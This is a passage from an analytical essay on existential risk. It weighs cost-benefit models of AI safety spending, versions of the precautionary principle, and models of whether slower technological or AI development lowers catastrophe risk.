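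| Change from the main assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. Without counting future generations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% and the other main assumptions unchanged, no spending would be justified.

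The large percentages are hard to reconcile with the simple calculation Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The mismatch appears to arise because the March 2025 version of the model counts only one year's lost consumption, not ten, against the value of the lives saved. If all ten years counted, spending nothing would be the best choice under the main assumptions and in many more of the simulations.

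Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending an entire year's GDP on safety would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $1,200 per American and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. It includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, whereas 8.1% of American GDP is more than $2 trillion a year. The two calculations use similar values for a life and similar levels of risk, but make very different assumptions about how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. Nobody has measured this effect, and it matters more to the answer than the exact value of a life.

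### Why governments may spend too little

The economist Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, discussed these estimates in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction*. He pointed out that economists usually study disasters that people recover from and have said little about extinction.

Leigh gave several reasons why governments and markets would spend too little on preventing such a disaster. Future people cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. A country that makes its laboratories safer also protects every other country, so each has a reason to let others pay. Companies keep most of the profit from a more powerful technology but bear only a small part of the risk. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a disaster.

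These are good reasons to think that actual spending falls short of the best amount, but they do not show what that amount is. On that question, Leigh relied partly on Jones. Leigh described a figure of more than 8% of GDP as the result of Jones's baseline calculation, but it is the average of Jones's simulations. It also depends on the same treatment of costs. Leigh did not recommend a sum, and he warned that not every remote danger deserves "an outsized response".

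### The price of precaution

People have to decide when to stop spending on safety. The philosopher Christian Munthe calls what they give up for safety the "price of precaution", which includes money, any new risks their precautions create, and benefits delayed or lost. They can nearly always do more research into a new technology's dangers before deciding whether to use it. With ordinary risks, the need for a decision eventually outweighs the value of knowing more. If humanity's survival is at stake, it is hard to see what could outweigh that value, and Munthe compares such a risk to a black hole that swallows every available resource.

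People who worry about existential risk often answer that they ask for only a modest effort. Munthe replies that they still have to explain why the effort should be modest, since the size of the loss seems to support doing more.

Munthe considers two possible limits. One is to look for an option that is good enough. If a new crop would reduce pesticide use but might harm wild plants, a reasonable period of testing could be good enough, and a much longer one would be hard to justify. Munthe admits that he has no complete account of what "good enough" means, and an option that leaves some chance of extinction may never seem to qualify. The other limit, which he slightly prefers, is practical. People are reluctant to start a project with no end in sight or to end one they have started, so they should agree in advance when they will stop. The stopping point may be somewhat arbitrary, as long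 as it lets useful work start and keeps that work from consuming everything else.

Cost-benefit analysis sets a less arbitrary limit, if we can estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though several countries might reasonably share the cost.

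The limit is much higher if future people count. Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save ten trillion expected lives. That would justify the cost of any programme humanity could afford. In Thorstad's simple model, if the risk is 20% a century, the same reduction would be worth half a year of life for the whole world. That would justify an enormous programme, but not one that made everyone much poorer for decades.

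## Precaution when probabilities are unknown

The calculations in the previous section all required estimates of the chance of a catastrophe and the amount by which some measure would lower it. For a technology that nobody has built yet, both estimates may be little better than guesses. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the dilemma this creates for cost-benefit analysis. Analysts who include a possible catastrophe of unknown probability get no definite answer, and those who leave it out ignore what may be the most important consequence of the decision. Using a best guess for the probability makes the result look more precise than the evidence allows.

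Some writers therefore defend early action without calculating its expected value. Most of them appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for or permit action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established that the harm is real.

### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for delay, but it does not require any particular measure, and the cost-effectiveness condition leaves room for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Ministers at Bergen had agreed on similar wording without that condition in 1990. The essay *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk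 and potential catastrophe* objects to the phrase "full scientific certainty" because nobody ever has full certainty, so the principle would always seem to be relevant.

The Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The strongest forms of the precautionary principle also shift the burden of proof to the people who want to act. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that nobody should be allowed to take an action suspected of risking severe public harm without "scientific near-certainty about its safety".

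Suppose researchers discover a method of redesigning viruses that could cure a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. The same method might let a small group make a virus that kills billions. The researchers can explain how such misuse might work, but nobody can say how probable it is.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, the government cannot delay cheap safeguards, such as checks on who buys the materials, just because the probability of harm is unknown. Under a strong form, the researchers cannot publish the method until they have shown it is safe. They may never be able to show this, because no experiment can reveal what a stranger will do with a published method.

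### Jonas on staking humanity

Hans Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* is often regarded as the foundation of the precautionary principle, thought people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), he thought this because the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict and the stakes are extremely high. Jonas based the rule on the moral axiom that nobody may ever make the existence or essence of humanity as a whole "a stake in the hazards of action".

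He also thought fear could teach people what they value, because they often discover it by imagining its loss. He therefore considered it a duty to imagine the disasters that technology might cause. People fear their own violent death without effort, but they have to cultivate fear for generations they will never meet.

The axiom applies only when humanity as a whole is at stake. If the redesigned virus could kill everyone, then for Jonas the mere possibility of extinction outweighs the forecast of a cure, even if the cure seems much more likely. More research might not change this. According to *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Guillaume, 2019), the precautionary principle allows governments to adjust their measures as knowledge improves, whereas Jonas believed the uncertainty would never go away.

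Jonas admitted he offered the axiom without proof. He tried to support it with a theory in which living things have purposes and purposes are good in themselves, but Guillaume thinks this comes close to assuming its own conclusion. The lack of proof may not matter much, since people who reject the theory can still think it wrong to gamble with humanity.

A more serious difficulty is that abandoning the method could also end humanity, since it might be the only way to make a vaccine in time to stop some future pandemic. Jonas's rule gives bad forecasts priority over good ones, but it provides no way to choose between two bad forecasts.

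Critics have also called Jonas an eco-authoritarian, because he wondered whether people might need a tyranny, or a "noble lie", to avert ecological disaster. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to persuade people to change before somebody forces them to. If so, Jonas is again using fear to teach. But anyone who took the passages as a plan would have to consider that a permanent tyranny might itself be an existential catastrophe.

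### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the researchers publish their method, the worst outcome is that billions die. If they abandon it, the disease continues to kill 500,000 people a year. Maximin therefore favours abandoning the method.

As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. It would reject a bet that cost one dollar and had a 99% chance of winning a million, because the worst outcome of betting is the loss of the dollar. The philosopher John Rawls accepted maximin only under special conditions. Stephen Gardiner adopted them in a 2006 paper on the precautionary principle, and added the last of these four:

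1. The people deciding do not know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the figures they have.
2. They care little about any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The first and last conditions seem to conflict, because anyone who knows that an outcome is realistic must have some evidence of how probable it is. Hopster resolves this by reading the first condition as requiring only that the probabilities be unclear.

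The second condition is harder to meet in the virus example, because the patients care a great deal about saving half a million lives a year. If another treatment worked almost as well, the condition would hold, and Gardiner's rule would favour abandoning the method. If there is no other treatment, the rule does not apply.

Maximin also assigns no value to partial protection. Suppose the government allows only licensed laboratories to use the method. This makes misuse less likely, but someone might still steal the method, so the worst outcome is as bad as if the researchers had published it. Even abandoning the method has the same worst outcome if scientists in another country might rediscover it. The infinite-loss version of the argument has a similar problem.

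Less extreme rules avoid this problem. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. Ambiguity aversion means acting as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely, while risk aversion means giving worse outcomes extra weight. Someone averse to ambiguity who thought the chance of misuse lay between 0.001% and 10% might act as if it were 10%. Licensing that lowered the upper figure to 1% would then be worthwhile.

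Another paper, *There is no core to precaution*, argues that no single rule can capture precaution and recommends several practices drawn from navigation instead. If that is right, the failures of maximin are no reason to abandon precaution. But a set of practices is harder to apply than a single rule when two of the practices conflict.

### Sunstein's objection and his limited rule

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing also creates risks. Publishing the viral method might lead to mass killing, but withholding it would leave patients to die. A rule against every option that might cause serious harm forbids both. It also forbids licensing, which delays the cure and might still fail to prevent misuse. The deaths from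 inaction are almost certain in this case, whereas Manson's objection to precaution relied on a far-fetched chain of events.

Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity*, an opinion article about climate change, lists asteroids, pandemics, wars, volcanic eruptions and other disasters, many of them unacceptable. Nobody has the resources to prevent all of them regardless of cost, so people still have to weigh costs and benefits.

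The philosopher Rupert Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, replies that precaution means considering all the risks together. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he gives the example of someone who never leaves home for fear of traffic, which is not cautious because lack of exercise is also dangerous. When both options carry grave risks, Read recommends looking for a third that does not. In the virus example, that might be a cure that works without the new method. This is good advice if such a cure exists, but otherwise it does not answer Sunstein.

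Sunstein supports some forms of precaution. *Paralyzing Principle* accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster can make sense, and compares this to insurance. *Laws of Fear* recommends a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities, is different from risk, where people do. Only the third reason depends on the probabilities being unknown, since the first two would justify correcting people's mistakes even if everyone knew the exact odds.

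In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) suggests that regulators facing irreversible harm buy an "option", which in finance is the right to make a trade later at an agreed price. In the virus example, the government could keep the method in a few secure laboratories while researchers investigated whether misuse was practical, and publish it if they found that it was not. The government could never withdraw the method after publishing it.

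It is hard to decide what the option is worth. If the cure works and there is no other treatment, each year of delay could result in up to 500,000 deaths. A delay makes sense only if the research has a reasonable chance of changing the decision and the danger it might prevent is serious enough. Sunstein's limited rule permits this kind of precaution, but somebody still has to estimate how likely the danger is.

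### Taleb's ruin argument

Taleb and his co-authors distinguish ruin, from which nobody recovers, from ordinary harm. A gambler who has a 1% chance of losing $100 on each bet will lose $100 on average over 100 bets, and can then continue playing. If each bet instead carries a 1% chance of losing everything, the gambler's chance of surviving 100 bets is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37%. No single bet looks especially reckless. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000, the gambler's chance of survival falls to the same level after 10,000 bets.

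Taleb and colleagues use the earlier calculation of survival with a constant hazard rate to criticise how people make decisions. If one small risk of ruin seems reasonable, so does the next, and a society that judges each risk separately may accept a very large total risk. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

Publishing the viral method once creates a lasting danger, because someone could misuse it in any later year. The reasoning that permits publishing this method would also permit publishing the next dangerous one. The ruin argument therefore counts against publication if the virus could irreversibly damage humanity as a whole.

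Taleb and colleagues would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms. They put small-scale nuclear power in this category, and think vaccination carries no systemic risk. But they apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread uncontrollably and interbreed with wild plants, and because many farmers grow the same variety. The argument is weaker here because people may be able to recover from a widespread harm. Even if a gene spread everywhere and could not be removed, it might not ruin humanity, and farmers could replace a failed variety with another crop.

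As with the hazard rate, ruin is inevitable only if the risks do not shrink too quickly. After a hundred exposures to a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, the chance of survival is still 99.99999999%. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some natural risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. New technologies have no such record, so the Earth's survival does not show which of their risks are small enough to ignore.

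The paper also argues separately that ruin lasts for ever and is therefore an infinite harm, so "we must do everything we can to avoid the catastrophe". This argument is close to premise 3 and has all the problems of the infinite-loss version, but the argument about repeated risks does not depend on it. Even Taleb and colleagues deny that a threat of ruin justifies every preventive measure, because interventions can create new dangers. They prefer to stop the dangerous activity or to put up barriers that keep its failures local.

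Their argument does show why doubts about a forecast can justify more caution. Suppose estimates of some harm follow a bell curve, and ruin lies four standard deviations above the central estimate. The chance of ruin is then about 1 in 32,000. If scientists know so little that the curve should be twice as wide, ruin lies only two standard deviations away, and its chance rises to about 1 in 44. The harm might also be smaller than expected, but that would not make up for the much greater chance of ruin.

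### How much evidence a threat needs

A rule that ignores probabilities could lead people to guard against anything they can imagine. Critics have asked whether people should act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, since nobody can prove that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster could harm only people at Loch Ness. This reply works for local dangers, but not for imaginary ones that could destroy the world.

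Hopster proposes two steps. A threat must first meet a minimum standard of evidence, which lawyers and philosophers call a *de minimis* requirement. After that, the more catastrophic the harm would be, the less further evidence is needed to justify precaution. Some people fear that 5G telephone networks will cause terrible damage to health, but without a credible scientific basis this fear fails at the first step, no matter how severe the damage would be.

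Hopster does not set a numerical threshold. He suggests considering:

- whether scientists understand a mechanism that could cause the harm;
- whether independent lines of evidence support it;
- how far experts agree, and how good their reasons are;
- whether the system is likely to produce surprises;
- whether anything similar has happened before.

In the virus example, a known mechanism and a successful experiment with a harmless virus would be strong reasons to take misuse seriously, while a novelist's description of an unstoppable plague would not. But requiring such evidence makes it hard to act against inventions that nobody has thought of, which may be the most dangerous ones. Evidence about past inventions could at most justify general preparations, such as stockpiles of protective equipment.

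Read thinks no formula can separate credible threats from mad ones. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that a doubt needs grounds, and that people can dismiss a vengeful "Giant Pumpkin" without calculating its probability. This is plausible for absurd threats, but sensible people disagree about harder cases, and an appeal to judgement does not settle who is right. Read, for example, thinks philosophers need not spend much time on the danger of artificial intelligence taking over, because climate change would probably cause civilisation to collapse first, whereas Ord considered artificial intelligence the largest existential risk of the next hundred years.

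Weak evidence raises another problem, which Hopster takes from the philosophers Adam Carter and Martin Peterson. Suppose a climate model gives an 18% chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and scientists think the model has a 50% chance of being sound. Multiplying the two gives 9%, so doubts about the model seem to weaken the case for precaution. Carter and Peterson find this strange, because a faulty model might also underestimate the risk.

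Hopster replies that they have allowed the outcome to change. If scientists doubt a forecast that the sea will rise by at most one metre, they should consider a rise of two metres, which is a reason for more caution. Once they have allowed for all their doubts and settled on a realistic worst case, weaker evidence for that case is a reason for less caution. This explains why doubt can work in both directions, but multiplication leaves out a term that the earlier formula for errors in safety reports included, the chance of collapse if the model is wrong. If that chance is 10%, the total is

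0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 10% = 14%

The 9% is therefore only a minimum.

When a probability is uncertain, Hopster recommends using the upper end of the realistic range. If scientists can say only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.001% and 10%, people should prepare as if the chance were 10%. This rule gives a definite answer without false precision, but the answer depends heavily on which estimates count as realistic.

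### Where the arguments agree

All four arguments are against publishing the viral method if misuse could kill everyone and patients already have a treatment that works almost as well. They lead to different conclusions if the facts change. In the table, patients have another treatment in the first two cases, and there is enough evidence of the threat in all three.

| Argument | Misuse could kill everyone | Misuse could kill ten million people at most | Publishing or withholding the method could each end humanity |
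|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Withhold | No answer | No answer |
| Gardiner's maximin | Withhold | Withhold, if ten million deaths are unacceptable | No answer, because the worst outcomes are equal |
| Sunstein's limited rule | Withhold, if the cost is reasonable | Weigh the costs, with extra caution | Weigh the costs and risks of both |
| Taleb and colleagues | Withhold | Use ordinary risk management | Look for a way to avoid both risks |

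Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed ten million people, so Jonas's axiom and the ruin argument do not cover such a disaster unless it might lead to something worse. Precaution against very large disasters therefore needs a partly different defence from precaution against existential catastrophe.

The last column may describe many real technologies, since the same knowledge can help people make weapons and vaccines. Choosing between the two dangers requires judging which is more likely, but it may not require exact figures. If publishing the method would let thousands of people misuse it, and withholding it would matter only in an unusual pandemic for which no other vaccine worked, that comparison could be enough to decide.

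A comparison can also show that partial protection is worthwhile. People who did not know the chance of ruin with or without licensing could still prefer licensing if it clearly lowered the risk and had only minor drawbacks. If licensing kept the cure from patients with no other treatment, people would need some idea of how much it lowered the risk before they could judge whether it was worthwhile, and they cannot get that from any of the four arguments.

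## Whether slower development is safer

The case for constraining technology assumes that constraint lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. Slowing development delays dangerous inventions, but it also delays protective ones and leaves people exposed to existing dangers for longer. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on where the risk comes from.

### Risk from time and risk from change

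State risk builds up with the time a society spends at a given level of technology. As long as countries keep nuclear missiles on alert, for example, every year brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, as when physicists set off the first atomic explosion. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, traces the distinction to Bostrom, who called the second kind "step risk", and takes the name "transition risk" from Ord.

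Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year at the present level of technology, and moving to the next level carries a one-time risk of 2%, however quickly people get there.

| Years at the present level | State risk | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2% | 6.8% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 2% | 4.4% |

Developing twice as fast roughly halves the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A society that never developed further would avoid the 2% transition risk, but it would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

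The next level might be more dangerous than the present one. For example, it might carry a risk of 1% a year for 50 years, until new protections end the danger. If the transition itself adds no risk, people have a 57.5% chance of surviving both periods if they first spend 50 years at the present level, and a 59% chance if they spend only 25. But hurrying raises the risk over the next 50 years from 5% to 24%, because the more dangerous period starts sooner. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive could reasonably prefer the slower path, even though it makes extinction slightly more likely in the end.

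The faster path is safer in the long run only because the danger eventually ends. If the risk stayed at 1% a year forever, extinction would be certain on both paths, and the slower path would at least postpone it.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

*Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), turns this reasoning into a general model. In its simplest form, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance that humanity survives is

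S = e⁻ˣ

Each level of technology adds to the cumulative hazard *X* an amount equal to its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend at that level. A "sector-neutral" acceleration speeds up harmful and protective technologies together, so people pass through the same levels in the same order but spend less time at each. This lowers *X*, even if the hazard rate rises for a while.

If the hazard rate never falls fast enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so a temporary acceleration does not change the outcome. A permanent acceleration might make survival possible. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the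 twentieth century again.

This simple model gives no reason to expect technology to become safer. The full model adds a planner who can give up consumption in return for safety:

C = Ax

δ = δ̄Aᵅxᵝ

Here *A* is both the level of technology and the most that people could consume. They consume *C*, a share *x* of that maximum, and give up the rest by banning risky processes or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the risk. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to *x*.

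Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety, *x* halves and the hazard rate also halves, since 2 × (½)² = ½. Growth can therefore supply the resources to offset the risk it creates, but only because the model assumes that β is greater than α. Otherwise, people could prevent catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

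Richer people have more reason to give up consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. In the model, a number γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, someone four times as rich as another person loses half as much well-being from giving up 1% of their consumption. A society therefore accepts new dangers in order to grow while it is poor, then spends heavily to reduce them once it is rich. The hazard rate rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

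In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, and the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate rises until about the middle of this century and then declines, which gives humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the model's formula, the hazard rate eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. If γ were 1 or less, the hazard rate would not fall fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever.

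### When faster development is more dangerous

Faster development can itself add to the danger, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate (the yearly risk) proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time people face it. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples, so the total risk doubles. This could happen if hurried developers skipped tests, or if several new technologies interacted before anyone understood them.

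An intermediate speed can then be safest. The earlier example had a state risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 2% over 50 years. If halving the time doubles the transition risk, the two risks add up to about 7% over 50 years, 6.5% over 25 years and 11% over ten. The total is lowest when the transition takes about 32 years.

In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, this rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. That rules out permanent stagnation as the safest choice, but the safest rate could still be well below the present one.

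Spending on safety makes acceleration more attractive in the model. Without such spending, acceleration raises the total transition risk if ζ is greater than 1. With the best policy, the threshold becomes 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5. The higher threshold applies only once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, which begins only around mid-century in the simulation. It also assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory.

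Policy failure is the other main exception. In one example, protection improves on a fixed schedule that growth cannot speed up, and the hazard rate equals the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity then has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, but none if it grows at least in proportion to time. The protection that treaties and regulators provide may improve in a somewhat similar way, because negotiating and building trust take years however rich the countries are.

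Trammell and Aschenbrenner say a policy failure would have to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety that wealth brings. That condition may be easy to meet, because their planner chooses *x* for the whole world, and nobody has this power in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. They cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output, though they think this leaves out much relevant spending and regulation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that countries might fail to coordinate, or AI systems' values might become fixed before people recognised the danger.

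The idea of an existential risk Kuznets curve goes back to Aschenbrenner's early draft (2019), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*. Thorstad considers it the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but objects that the early model treats consumption as the source of the risk. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, so a society that consumed less might be no safer.

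Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model avoids this problem, and technology does raise the hazard rate directly in that model. But part of the objection still applies, because the model assumes that people can make any technology safe by giving up enough consumption. This is plausible for reactors, which a government can inspect or close. If anyone could make a lethal virus at home, money would help only if it could buy a defence or a way to stop people from making the virus.

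### Jones's choice between growth and survival

In another model, stopping is safe. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue the rapid development of AI and when they should stop. In a summary by Tom Houlden (2024), people can turn AI on for as long as they like. While it is on, the economy grows unusually fast and there is a constant yearly risk of extinction. Once they turn it off, both the growth and the risk end. (This is a different question from how much to spend on AI safety, which Jones took up later.)

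The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones treats as a measure of risk aversion. Suppose each year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. People should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk of losing everything then offsets the 10% gain.

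If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, the value of a year of life reaches that level after 40 years. Consumption has then grown more than 50-fold, and the total risk of extinction is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports the same one-in-three gamble, which surprised Jones. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, so people should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

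A higher γ makes the planner more cautious in both models, but in different ways. Jones's planner stops, because stopping removes the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner keeps the economy growing and spends more on safety, because the world is already dangerous and growth helps pay for protection. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, since it depends on how much danger would remain if people stopped.

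### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. He counts only the interests of people now alive, so death from ordinary causes becomes a major cost of delay. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%:

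(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research may lower the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching now, and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to several cases.

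| Risk of launching now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting gains little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. People who care less about distant years, or value each extra year of life less than the one before, should usually wait somewhat longer.

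Bostrom also expects safety research to be most productive just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to military projects or less careful countries. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden when work resumed. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

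The result depends largely on counting only people now alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Critics commenting on the paper on the forum LessWrong objected that living people also care whether humanity continues after them. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the restricted view as a complete ethics, and that governments already give far more weight to their present citizens than to people who might live in future millennia. He had also planned to study which timing minimises existential risk, but left this for later work.

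Binder's model illustrates how different that answer could be. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the background hazard, which is the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, research reduces this risk by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year until a successful launch removes it. Someone who wanted only to prevent extinction would wait about 29 years. Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same risk and rate of progress.

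### What people do with the extra time

A delay lowers transition risk only if people use it to make the transition safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and more capable models. Slowing development adds months of state risk from the company's existing models, and the transition risk stays the same unless the company learns something useful in the meantime. It learns nothing about safety if it uses all its computers to serve customers during a pause.

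Gan's example uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development takes 18 months at full speed. Suppose a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing, if the company starts a year late, it can match the original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

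These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes the company could halve the danger in about 2.9 months by putting all its computing power into safety research. To stay under his limit on monthly risk, the company must reduce the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings, which takes at least 17 months. If research were half as productive, this would take more than 34 months, longer than the 30 months he allows for all of development. The company would then have to break either the limit on risk or the limit on delay. This matters for the 2026 calls to slow AI, whose supporters expect a delay of a year or two to produce useful safety work.

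### Differential technological development

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace of development. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development recommends delaying dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against it.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 30, with a 1% risk of disaster each year in between.

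| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | year 10 | year 30 | 18% |
| Slow everything by half | year 20 | year 60 | 33% |
| Double the speed of everything | year 5 | year 15 | 10% |
| Slow only the dangerous technology by half | year 20 | year 30 | 10% |
| Double the speed of only the defence | year 10 | year 15 | 5% |
| Do both selective measures | year 20 | year 15 | none |

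A general slowdown is the worst policy here, because it lengthens the time between a danger appearing and a defence being ready. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that selective measures can do better than speeding up or slowing down all research. They suggest, for example, that supporting vaccines while discouraging techniques for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than either.

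Bostrom's example of a technology to delay is laser isotope separation. Nuclear reactors and bombs both need uranium with an increased share of the isotope uranium-235. Lasers can separate it from uranium-238 by exciting only one of the two isotopes. A laser plant might be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less electricity, which would make it harder for inspectors to find. Delaying the technology would mean giving up a modest civilian benefit, somewhat cheaper reactor fuel, but it could keep bombs hard to build.

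Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more emphasis on building defences in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, favours technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He also prefers defences that do not put a central authority in control. His approach avoids some of the dangers of a worldwide ban, but it works only against threats that somebody can find a defence against.

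Defensive technology can also help an attacker. A better way of tracking submarines could protect a country from submarine-launched missiles, but it could also allow the "safe first strike" that Bostrom feared.

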